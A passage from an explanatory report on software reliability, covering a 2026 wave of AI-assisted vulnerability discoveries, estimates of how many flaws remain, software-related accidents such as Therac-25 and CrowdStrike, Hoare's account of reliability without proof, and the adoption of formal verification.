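One event is very little to base a rate on, but the gap here is so large that the uncertainty makes little difference. If the true density were 1.1 per million lines, five million lines would contain 5.5 such flaws on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be under 3%. A density much above 1.1 is therefore hard to reconcile with the count, and even 1.1 is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

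A bigger worry is that the two figures may not be comparable. People have searched Android's C and C++ for many years, whereas most of its Rust is new, and vulnerabilities often take years to find. But even if nine out of ten flaws in the Rust code are still undiscovered, its density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++. Another objection is that Rust allows "unsafe" blocks, where programmers switch off some of its checks to work directly with hardware or with code in other languages. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks, and the near miss occurred in one. Counting only those roughly 200,000 lines gives 5 flaws per million, which is still 200 times lower than for C and C++.

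This advantage covers only one class of mistake. A Rust compiler would accept the library program's 28-day February. Google withdraws medium and large Rust changes to Android about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, which is some evidence that Android's Rust has fewer defects of other kinds too. The comparison is fairer because many of the same engineers write both languages, although they may use them for different jobs.

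### The discoveries of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Mozilla used on Firefox, could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI started a comparable programme in May.

Epoch AI then counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Oracle, Linux and Mozilla. There were about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490. (Epoch had earlier put that record near 440, but organisations revise their severity ratings after publication, so past months can change.)

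The rise in this series is harder to dismiss than the rise in the overall total. The series leaves out VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products, so neither of the two organisations behind the early growth in CVEs can have caused the rise. Epoch considers it almost certain that AI made flaws easier to find, and adds that people may also have become more eager to look for them.

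Epoch's counts for all organisations run to the start of December. They are larger, and they include the reporters whose habits changed.

| Month | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

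From June to October the total grew by 14% to 26% a month. In November it grew by 1%, and the number rated high or critical fell by 6%. It is too early to call this a peak, because the dates are publication dates and the slowdown may only mean that the people who check and publish reports were working at full capacity.

AI's share of the wave is uncertain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a sceptical review of Anthropic's programme by a company that sells vulnerability data, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in the year to early November. This is a lower limit for AI as a whole, because it leaves out discoveries that people made with other companies' models and counts each bundle of Firefox bugs once.

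The Firefox discoveries show how long a flaw can stay hidden in a program that many people examine. The 15-year-old bug that Mozilla described was in the code for "legend", an element that labels a group of fields in a web form. The 20-year-old one was in the code for XSLT, a language for converting documents from one form to another. Each flaw was present in every Firefox release until its discovery but missing from the vulnerability statistics for those years.

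### Is the stock running out?

The wave may mean that software was always worse than people believed, and the old bugs make this hard to deny. Figures in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) show that Mozilla fixed nearly 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Some of those bugs may have been new, but many must have been in the browser while the monthly counts of fixes looked low and steady.

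Mozilla itself is more hopeful. "The defects are finite," it wrote, adding that defenders could at last find them all. The two readings are compatible, since there may be more defects than anyone thought and still few enough to eliminate. Mozilla's first claim is trivially true of a program that nobody changes. Whether people can eliminate all the defects depends on how many there are, how fast people find and repair them, and how fast new code adds more.

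A simple model shows why the April figure cannot settle this question. Suppose a browser gains 20 new security flaws a month and, before an AI tool arrives, its developers find and fix 20 a month. The total number of flaws then stays constant, at 2,000 in one version of the model and 20,000 in the other. The new tool finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, and the developers fix everything it finds.

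| | Smaller stock | Larger stock |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share the tool finds each month | 20% | 2% |
| Found in month 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Found in month 7 | 120 | 357 |
| Found in month 13 | 46 | 318 |

In both versions, discoveries first jump twentyfold, much as they did in Firefox. A year later, discoveries in the version with the smaller stock of flaws have dropped most of the way back to 20 a month, the rate at which new flaws arrive, while those in the version with the larger stock have barely fallen.

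Later discovery rates in Firefox would therefore be good evidence, provided that Mozilla kept searching as hard as before. A steep fall would suggest that it was running out of flaws this kind of tool can find. A count that stayed in the hundreds would suggest either a much larger stock or new code that was adding flaws faster than before. The ages of the bugs would help to distinguish the two. If developers were clearing out the old stock, a growing share of the discoveries would be in recently written code. If old flaws kept turning up at the same rate, many would still remain.

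Even if the count fell, a better tool might find vulnerabilities that earlier ones had missed. According to Gamblin's update, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Had the search stopped after the first round, a low count would have reflected the model's limits more than the browser's security. The search effort may also have grown between rounds, so these figures don't cleanly compare the two models. A better test would be to run each new model on the same old version of Firefox, with the same budget, and count the serious flaws that its predecessors had missed.

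Researchers can also estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between searches, as ecologists do to count fish. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team working independently finds 80, and 40 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 80/0.4 = 200 in total. A larger overlap would give a smaller estimate.

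Searchers seem to be finding the same flaws more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising. Partly for this reason, the updated policy normally gives software makers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public list of findings rose from 2 in early September to 1,670, or 4.4% of all findings, in early November. Some of that increase may reflect when Anthropic recorded the duplicates, since it updates the list in occasional large batches.

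More rediscovery is weak evidence that the stock of flaws is shrinking. The fish method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Language models probably find and miss similar kinds of flaws, so their lists would overlap even if many harder flaws remained. The method would then underestimate the stock, perhaps badly.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are a little more encouraging. By early November, its developers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They rejected 19 and confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl may have few serious flaws left, or this scanner may have been unable to find them.

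Flaws still have to be repaired once they are found, however, and this has been slow outside well-staffed projects like Firefox. Anthropic's list contained 37,966 findings on 2 November, but only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck had itself traced about twice that many CVEs to Anthropic, so the list was probably out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports better numbers for the end of the month. Of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, 629 were confirmed as patched, or about one in eight. Until developers repair the rest and users install the new versions, the flaws remain in the software people use, and more people know how to find them.

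## How often do software failures cause harm, and why not more often?

Coding errors have caused few known deaths, considering how much people rely on software. The counts are poor, though, and miss an unknown number of cases. Most of the deaths that researchers have counted resulted from problems in how people and computers worked together, and often the code did exactly what its designers had asked for. Programs with thousands of defects can run for years without hurting anyone because most defects almost never cause a failure, and because engineers add checks, fallbacks and repairs. These protections depend on time in use, a fairly stable design and people who understand the code.

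### Hoare's puzzle

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why twenty years of gloomy predictions about software had turned out wrong. He was a pioneer of proving programs correct, and the predictions had helped to justify that research.

Crude estimates at the time were that professional programmers delivered between one and ten errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a telephone exchange with ten million lines would have contained between 10,000 and 100,000 errors. Almost nobody had proved any of this code correct, yet exchanges of that size and larger ran continuously, received thousands of updates a year and made telephone service much more reliable.

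Hoare also wrote that, of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, software errors could explain only ten or so, most of them from wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. He took this from an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie.

### What MacKenzie counted

*Computer-related accidental death* (MacKenzie, 1994) estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide, give or take 1,000, had died in computer-related accidents by the end of 1992. MacKenzie drew largely on the Risks Forum, an online digest of computer mishaps reported by readers. He defined each word of his title, then sorted the deaths into those with physical causes, those due to software error and those that arose from the interaction between people and computers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts the share due to coding errors at 3%, which would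 be roughly 33 people.

Hoare's version doesn't match this. Ten deaths out of several thousand is well under 1%, and a single event shows that ten is too low. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept it, and a government investigation blamed a software error. (One could reasonably object that the Iraqi missile killed them, which shows how much depends on the definition of "related".)

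MacKenzie considered his data inadequate and called for systematic collection. The Risks Forum relies mostly on the popular press, and the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. If a hospital computer shows the wrong dose and one patient dies, the death may never appear on a list like his. MacKenzie also found that a design defect was rarely the only cause of a death, so any percentage depends on how one divides the blame.

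Fifteen years later the situation had hardly improved. Jackson (2009) pointed out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that no US government agency was responsible for investigating software failures, or even for recording the fatal accidents they contributed to. A federal agency did record all fatal car crashes, then about 40,000 a year. Counts of software deaths also can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many hours the software ran. And they leave out the people whom software saved, for example by warning pilots that they were about to fly into the ground.

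### Deaths in the news

The largest later count comes from newspapers and trade magazines. For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (2014), Ko, Dosono and Duriseti searched three archives for English-language articles from 1980 to mid-2012 that contained "glitch", the only one of eight words they tried that usually referred to software. A program grouped the 386,381 articles into 58,577 stories. The researchers read 6,705 of these and judged that 3,977 were about software problems. Of those, 47 reported a total of at least 1,691 deaths. The researchers thought the archives contained roughly 35,000 stories about software problems, and scaled up the death count to estimate about 15,000 deaths.

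That estimate is probably much too high, because scaling up assumes that the little-reported stories were as deadly as the widely reported ones. The researchers read the stories with six or more articles, but only a random sample of the rest. Plane crashes accounted for most of the large death tolls, and a crash that kills 200 people gets wide coverage, so most such crashes would already have been among the stories they read.

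It is also doubtful that software caused some of the 1,691 deaths. They include 102 that the Los Angeles Times linked to sudden acceleration and other problems in Toyota cars. US government investigators later found no electronic fault that would explain the acceleration, though expert witnesses in a 2013 trial disputed this. On the other hand, the search missed deaths that were reported in other languages or without the search terms, and deaths that no journalist heard about.

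The share of software stories that reported a death rose slightly over the three decades, but chance could explain the increase. The share that reported injuries rose by a statistically significant amount. Neither share measures how often software fails, and both could have risen because journalists lost interest in minor glitches as these became familiar.

### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

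Airlines have the most reassuring record. In 2007 the National Research Council found that investigators had generally not blamed software directly for any airline disaster, although software had played a part in several. In 1997 a Korean Air 747 crashed in Guam, killing more than 200 people. A warning system on the ground would almost certainly have prevented the accident had it been configured correctly.

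The evidence on medical devices is more worrying and much less complete. Between 1992 and 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls, or 7.7%, to faulty software. From 1990 to 2000, software problems led to the recall of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41% of those recalled. Unlike a worn part, which usually fails in one patient's device, a software defect is present in every copy.

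Recalls count only the defects that someone caught, so a rise in recalls may mean more defects or better vigilance. Deaths would be more informative, but the FDA's records do not separate out those involving software. They list almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005. If software's share of the deaths equalled its share of the recalls, it would have contributed to about 2,300. There is no good reason to assume that the shares were equal, but the example shows why a total of ten is little reassurance. Hospitals also report few of their device failures to the FDA. A 1986 government survey of more than 1,000 failures found that only 1% had been reported, and Jackson estimates 1 in 40.

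There are recalls for cars, but no comparable record of harm. In 2005, for example, Toyota identified a defect in 23,900 Prius hybrids that could make them stall or shut down at high speed. Ko and her colleagues cite research showing that car makers were recalling vehicles for software defects more often than ever, an increase one would expect as cars came to contain more software.

Outages are far more common than deaths. About 40% of the software stories that Ko's team read reported a delay, typically of hours or days, and this share had not changed significantly since the late 1990s. According to the National Research Council, automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe. When thousands of organisations install the same product, one failure can stop all of them at once.

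### Three accidents with different causes

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a radiation therapy machine with defective code gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987. In some of the accidents, the operator corrected a treatment setting within a few seconds, and the software failed to pass the correction to every part of the machine. The previous model, the Therac-20, had a related defect, but it did no known harm because separate circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam. The designers of the Therac-25 had left much of this protection to the software.

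The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that was built to a faulty specification. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The specification allowed MCAS to do this repeatedly on the readings of a single sensor, and was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise what was happening. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down, leading to two crashes that killed 346 people. Because MCAS did what the specification required, proving that the code met the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

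Jackson describes an earlier case of the same kind. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software allowed it only when the wheels were turning. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skidded without its wheels turning. The software correctly followed the rule and kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft overran the runway.

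A coding error caused CrowdStrike's outage, and the way the company released its updates made it a disaster. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a new data file that referred to 21 input values, although the program reading it supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory and crashed the whole computer. A checking tool should have rejected the file but had a bug of its own. Because CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, about 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

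Better code would have prevented the Therac-25 overdoses and the CrowdStrike crashes, but not the loss of the two 737 MAX aircraft. The National Research Council concludes that coding errors are generally a small part of the problem. It argues that most trouble comes from mistakes about what the software should do, and much of the rest from designs that confuse users. Security is the main exception, because most vulnerabilities that attackers exploit are in the code itself.

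### Most defects almost never cause a failure

Ed Adams's 1984 study at IBM used the service records of several large software products to examine whether customers should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them trouble. He assumed that each defect caused problems at random, at its own rate. He estimated that each defect in the rarest third would cause a problem roughly once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. Adams could detect such defects only because many customers ran the same products. With 5,000 machines in use, a defect that rare causes a problem for some customer about once a year.

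An invented program with 1,000 defects shows what follows from this.

| Kind of defect | Number | Each causes a failure once in | Failures per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 20 | 5 years | 4.00 |
| Occasional | 650 | 1,000 years | 0.65 |
| Rare | 330 | 5,000 years | 0.07 |
| All | 1,000 | | 4.72 |

Suppose the programmers remove 900 defects, including all the rare ones and 570 of the occasional ones. The program now has a tenth of its former defect density, but it still fails 4.08 times a year, only 14% less often than before. Removing just the 20 frequent defects would have cut failures by 85%.

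Ordinary use helps to find the right ones. A defect that causes failures at a rate r has a chance of

1 − exp(−rT)

of having shown itself after T machine-years of use. With ten machines running for a year, T is 10. The chance is 86% for each frequent defect, 1% for each occasional one and 0.2% for each rare one. If the programmers fix whatever turns up, they remove about 24 of the 1,000 defects and cut the failure rate by almost three-quarters.

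Hoare compared these defects to mosquitoes. A few bite at once, so people swat them, and the much larger number that remain hardly ever bite. He thought the remaining defects rarely cause failures because customers use even the most general programs in stereotyped ways and soon run nearly all the code paths they will ever need. His division of bugs into two kinds was a conjecture. Adams's data support the general idea, although the defects he studied caused failures at a wide range of rates and did not fall into two groups.

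Hoare wrote that engineers often estimate that a newly found error in a mature system would not recur for 5,000 years. If customers report a hundred such errors a year, he calculated, the code must contain about half a million. At a hundred fixes a year, reducing the error rate by 20% would take a thousand years.

Hoare's estimate of half a million errors, and the conclusion that repair is hopeless, hold only if the 5,000 years refer to all the customers taken together. If they refer instead to one machine, as in Adams's study, and 1,000 machines are in use, some machine would meet any given error every five years on average. A hundred reports a year would then imply about 500 errors, and fixing each one as it appeared would remove nearly a fifth of them in the first year. Half a million is not an absurd number, since a system of 50 million lines would contain that many at ten errors per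 thousand lines.

Adams gave a better reason for leaving rare defects alone, which is that fixes can introduce new ones. In the experiments mentioned earlier, one correction in seven was faulty. At that rate, fixing seven rare defects in the invented program would prevent 0.0014 failures per machine per year but introduce one new defect. If the new defect had the program's average failure rate, it would add 0.0047 failures per machine per year, making the program less reliable overall. Adams concluded that for software with a long history of use, the typical customer should generally wait for a problem before installing a fix.

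That advice does not apply to security. Attackers search for unusual inputs and then use them repeatedly, so a defect that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years can cause a failure on every machine in a day. The advice also ignores severity, since a rare defect that delivers a fatal dose matters more than a frequent one that misplaces a heading.

Debugging through use works best when many people run the same program for a long time. Only eleven Therac-25 machines were installed, so other users had little chance to discover a dangerous sequence of keystrokes first. The design also has to stay fairly stable. Hoare observed that the error rate rises sharply again when a supplier delivers a new version, and of the 242 software-related device recalls in the FDA's study, 192 came from defects that programmers introduced while changing existing software. Code that AI writes quickly can also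 benefit from use, if people then leave it in place for long enough.

### Review and testing

The first reason Hoare gave was careful management. In well-run projects, the best designers review the requirements, then the specification, the design and the code, and they can send work back at each stage. Hoare thought the earliest reviews were the most valuable, because most projects that were cancelled or failed had started to go wrong while people were still working out what the customer needed. The 737 MAX and Warsaw accidents fit this view, since reviewers could have questioned both rules before anyone wrote the code.

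A review is only as good as the reviewers' understanding. According to Hoare, they need, among other things, knowledge of the application, of the old code and of how early decisions work out in operation, and the patience for long stretches of dull work. The programmer also has to explain and defend the code to colleagues. If a language model produces code faster than people can read it, or nobody involved can explain why the code is as it is, the review meeting may still take place but will lose most of its value.

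Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs, but Hoare argued that they can still make it reliable by improving the methods used to write it. He borrowed the idea from factories, where a failed test leads engineers to examine the production line as well as the faulty item. A failed software test should likewise prompt people to ask what in their methods let the error through. If a program passes a severe set of tests the first time, that is evidence that its makers work well and that the untested parts are probably good too.

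This reasoning applies only if the production process stays the same long enough to build a track record. Hoare believed that the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines. If a company uses a language model to write its code and replaces that model several times a year, it has to rebuild much of that record each time. The tests must also be hard to predict. Hoare recommended preparing more tests than anyone could run and choosing among them at random at the last minute, because programmers under pressure might otherwise adapt the code to pass the tests and neglect the rest of the specification.

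The reliability of airline software may depend on developers' attitudes as well as on procedures. The main aviation standard, DO-178B, requires an expensive kind of testing for software whose failure could be catastrophic. One study found no discernible difference in remaining defects between software tested this way and software from the next level down, and both contained serious defects. Even so, aviation software has an excellent record. The National Research Council suggests that the standard may work indirectly, by sustaining a culture in which developers know that lives depend on them, distrust their intuition and welcome criticism.

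### Over-engineering

Programmers build in safety margins, much as civil engineers make a beam several times stronger than their calculations require. They check for conditions that should never arise, reserve more memory than they need and reject incoming messages that look implausible. Hoare reported that normal testing and operation executed less than 20% of the code in a large system, and thought such precautions might be part of the reason.

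Telephone companies ran programs called software audits, which searched the system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. These audits increased the average time between crashes from hours to months, though the underlying defects remained and the system occasionally dropped a call. If the audits failed, engineers could restart the system from a recent valid state so quickly that hardly anyone noticed. Other operators restart healthy systems on a schedule, before small errors can build up.

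Such measures require a safe state to fall back on. Losing a phone call is acceptable, but Hoare noted that one could hardly recommend the same approach for air traffic control. The protection should also be independent of what it protects, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 were. If one language model writes both a program and its safety checks, a single misunderstanding may cause errors in both.

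Extra code can also contain defects. Programmers often add a feature by copying working code and changing the copy, which avoids disturbing the original. If the original had an error, someone must later find and fix it in every copy. Language models make it very easy to produce copies, so their users could run into this problem sooner.

Hoare also gave mathematical theory some credit, mostly for its influence on programming languages and habits. Type checking, for instance, lets a compiler reject a program that treats a name as a number, so programmers benefit without proving anything. This explanation depends less than Hoare's others on who writes the code, because a compiler applies the same rules to a person's program and a language model's.

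### The people who keep systems running

A later blog post with the same title as Hoare's paper, *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, argues that Hoare left out the people who operate the systems, except as a source of error. The post argues that whole systems of software and people became reliable, but that software on its own never became so reliable.

A failure in California in 2004 supports this. The radio system at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale contained a timer that shut the system down when it reached zero. The US aviation authority knew about the defect, was distributing a fix, and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime. The restarts would have worked indefinitely, but staff missed one. On 14 September controllers lost contact with aircraft over a wide area, and the backup system failed within a minute of taking over. Aircraft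 came too close to each other at least five times, and according to press reports only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented an accident.

Before that day, the Palmdale system would have looked reliable from its record of failures in service, although it was certain to fail if anyone forgot the restart. Many organisations rely on similar workarounds, which last only as long as someone remembers why they are there. Engineers can easily lose that knowledge when they replace old code or let a language model rewrite it.

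### Releasing to a few machines first

Today's software companies also use protections that Hoare's paper hardly mentions. These limit how many people each defect can affect, rather than trying to remove every defect in advance. In a staged release, a company sends a new version to a small share of its users, then gradually extends the release. Monitoring programs count crashes, errors and slow responses throughout. If these increase, engineers roll back, which means restoring the previous version.

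If a new version crashes a fraction p of machines during the trial, the chance of seeing at least one crash among n machines is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every Windows machine that loaded it, so even a trial on a hundred customers' machines would have exposed the defect. If the company had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Rarer defects are harder to catch this way. If a defect crashes one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has only a 10% chance of producing a crash, while a trial on 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. Staged release therefore works much better for a company with millions of users than for a hospital that runs one copy of a specialised program.

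Rollback also has to be possible. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but machines that were already crashing could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Rollback cannot undo a radiation overdose or a plane crash. Monitoring detects only what someone thought to measure, so it would detect a crash at once but can miss a program that calculates slightly wrong doses.

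The trial must also last long enough. A one-week trial could not have revealed the Palmdale timer defect, which did no harm as long as staff restarted the system every 30 days. Frequent releases shorten the trial each version gets. Suppose the owners of the invented program run it on 1,000 machines and have a language model rewrite it completely every week. Each version then gets about 19 machine-years of use, which is enough to reveal 98% of the frequent defects but only 2% of the occasional ones. The next week's version has new defects of both kinds.

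## How widely has formal verification been adopted, and what has it delivered?

Engineers have used formal verification for driverless metros, a compiler for aircraft software, an operating-system kernel, encryption code in web browsers and part of Amazon's cloud. It still covers almost certainly under 1% of the lines of software in use. People have found very few defects in the verified code. Most known defects in these systems are in the specifications, the assumptions and the unproved code around it. A proof can prevent a failure the first time a program runs, which debugging through use cannot do.

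### A proof about a very small program

Suppose the library charges a fixed rate for each day a book is late, and a function adds up the fine one day at a time:

```
fine(days, rate):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < days:
        total = total + rate
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

The precondition states what must be true when the function starts: days is a whole number, zero or more. The postcondition states what must be true when it finishes: total = days × rate. Testers could try 0, 1 and 30 days, but a proof has to cover every number of days. It does so with an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is

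total = i × rate, and i ≤ days.

1. At the start, total and i are both 0, and 0 = 0 × rate. The precondition guarantees that 0 ≤ days.
2. If the invariant holds and the loop runs again, total becomes i × rate + rate, which is (i + 1) × rate. That matches the new value of i. The loop runs only when i is less than days, so the new i is still no greater than days.
3. The loop stops when i is no longer less than days. Since i is also no greater than days, the two are equal, and total = days × rate.

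The loop must stop because i rises by 1 each time. If other code calls the function with −3 days, the loop never runs and the function returns 0, which does not equal −3 × rate. The proof is still correct, but it covers only calls that meet the precondition.

In 1969 Hoare devised rules for extracting statements like these three from an annotated program. Proving them all, by hand or by machine, establishes that the program is correct. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) gives a crude estimate that faster computers and better algorithms had improved automatic proof about a trillionfold since 1969. People still do much of the work, such as finding invariants and guiding the harder proofs.

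The proof above also assumes that numbers can grow without limit. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with two almost identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The Haskell program prints the correct 33-digit answer, but the OCaml program prints a wrong 18-digit one because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size. A proof about real machines would therefore need a stronger precondition that limits the size of the fine.

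Even experts can overlook inputs that make a program fail. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2010) gives a one-line C program that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, with the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 16), run every line and every branch. The paper points out that two bugs remain, because the program divides by zero when given (0, −1) or (−1, 0). The paper does not mention that on a machine with 32-bit integers, the pair (−2,147,483,648, −1) makes the program compute 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest integer it can store. A verification tool that models C's integers accurately would not accept the program until someone ruled out all these inputs.

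### From the Paris metro to Amazon's cloud

Paris metro line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which they first describe in logic and set theory what the software must do. They then add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report that 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of the language Ada. They also report that nobody had found a bug since the proof was complete, either in later testing or in more than twenty years of service. Lecomte's group works for the company that develops the B tools, so this report is not independent.

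According to a post on a safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, the project had 27,800 statements to prove about the functions that matter for safety. Software proved about 92% of them automatically, and the remaining 2,250 or so took people 7.1 months of work. The train maker Alstom now uses the method in a control system that runs on around 100 metro lines, according to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024). Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines.

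Chip makers turned to proof after 1994, when a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company about $475 million. Arithmetic circuits suit proof well because everyone agrees on the right answer and mistakes are very expensive to correct after sale.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can make a program behave wrongly even if its source code has been proved correct. CompCert's developers proved that the translated program behaves as the source code specifies. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert let Airbus cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

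The operating-system kernel seL4 is much smaller than Linux because it leaves jobs such as running devices and storing files to separate programs. In 2009 its developers finished proving that 7,500 lines of its C code do exactly what the specification states. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the proof at 200,000 lines. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. They now also cover the translation into machine code and the kernel's ability to keep programs from reading or altering each other's data. The Chinese car maker NIO has used seL4 in vehicles since 2024, and another company uses it in a system that lets air traffic controllers talk to pilots.

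Cryptographic code also has exact specifications, and a small error in it can expose the data of everyone who uses it. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere began Project Everest to verify the software that protects web connections. *Everest perspectives* explains that they wanted components companies could adopt one at a time, because few users would replace a whole system. This approach worked for HACL*, a library connected with the project. Firefox has included verified routines from it since 2017, and Linux later adopted some.

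Amazon's engineers spent four years on a verified version of the engine that decides whether to authorise requests to its cloud services, and put it into production in early 2024. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* reports that it behaves like the old engine but is three times faster. The engineers could optimise it boldly because they could prove that each new version still met the specification. They also had the unusual advantage of an old engine that already defined what the new one should do.

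Sizes and costs vary enormously. Most of the figures below come from *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023). Those in the seL4 row come from the kernel's developers.

| System | Main properties proved | Lines of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Translation preserves a program's meaning | 135,000 | 6 |
| seL4, first proof | C code meets its specification | 7,500 | 11 |
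| HACL* | Correct results, security, memory safety | 31,000 | under 1 |
| s2n, Amazon's encryption software (part) | Correct results, security | 700 | over 3 |
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | No run-time errors, memory safety, some functions | 250,000 | over 50 |

On these figures, one person-year covered at most about 230 lines of s2n, but more than 31,000 lines of HACL*. Much of this gap must come from differences in what people counted. The seL4 kernel's own proof took 11 person-years, but the total was about 20 when Klein and colleagues included tools and reusable libraries. The HACL* figure presumably leaves out such work, since Everest started with 21 researchers and engineers at Microsoft alone. Line counts can also include specifications and proofs when people write these in the same language as the program.

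### Do proofs remove defects?

The seL4 project recorded 160 bugs in its C code, 16 found through testing and early use and 144 during the proof. Those 144 amount to about 19 per thousand lines, and many were serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. A company selling an unverified kernel would have tested it for much longer, so these figures don't show that testing can find only a tenth of a program's bugs. But the proof found bugs of every kind that violated the specification, including some that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

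Earlier, the team made about 500 changes to its first specification and a more detailed one while comparing them. Roughly half corrected errors in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

A testing tool called Csmith gives better evidence because it puts verified and ordinary software through the same test. Csmith writes random C programs whose behaviour the language fully defines. Testers compile each program with several compilers and run the compiled versions. If their outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In 2011 Yang and colleagues reported that Csmith had found many cases in which ordinary compilers silently produced wrong code, but none caused by the verified parts of CompCert. The faults it found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. CompCert does less to speed up programs than the big commercial and open-source compilers, so it has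 fewer opportunities to go wrong. That might explain why Csmith found fewer faults, but it doesn't explain well why it found none in the verified parts.

Proofs about a model of a program can also be useful, and they take much less work. Huang and colleagues describe a Dutch road tunnel whose control software had passed unit tests and code review. A doctoral student spent two weeks modelling and analysing it, and found that a particular combination of timing and events could make the software stop responding. Amazon's engineers also found a bug in the design of DynamoDB, one of the company's databases, that reviews and extensive testing had missed.

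In a demonstration for the US defence research agency DARPA, professional hackers received full access to the camera software on an unmanned helicopter running the verified kernel seL4. They could crash that software but not interfere with the flight, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the foundation exists to promote the kernel. But the result is consistent with the proof, since seL4 is supposed to keep a compromised program from affecting the others.

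### Defects outside the proof

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that each let several computers work together over a network. They found bugs in all three, in the specifications, in assumptions about the systems' environment, and in the interfaces between verified and unverified code.

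The fine function shows how an interface between verified and unverified code can go wrong. Suppose an unverified part of the library program subtracts the due date from the return date and passes the result to the function. If a reader returns a book three days early, the result is −3 and the precondition fails. The function happens to return a harmless 0, but a verified database that receives a damaged message from unverified network code might lose data, even though every step of its proof is correct. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 practitioners, eight of whom mentioned the difficulty of connecting verified code to unverified components.

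Fonseca's results count against the claim that verified systems are free of bugs, but they do not show that verification failed to do what it is designed to do. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier survey of verified distributed systems, which concluded that proof prevents errors in protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate) but that engineers still have to test the assumptions behind the proof.

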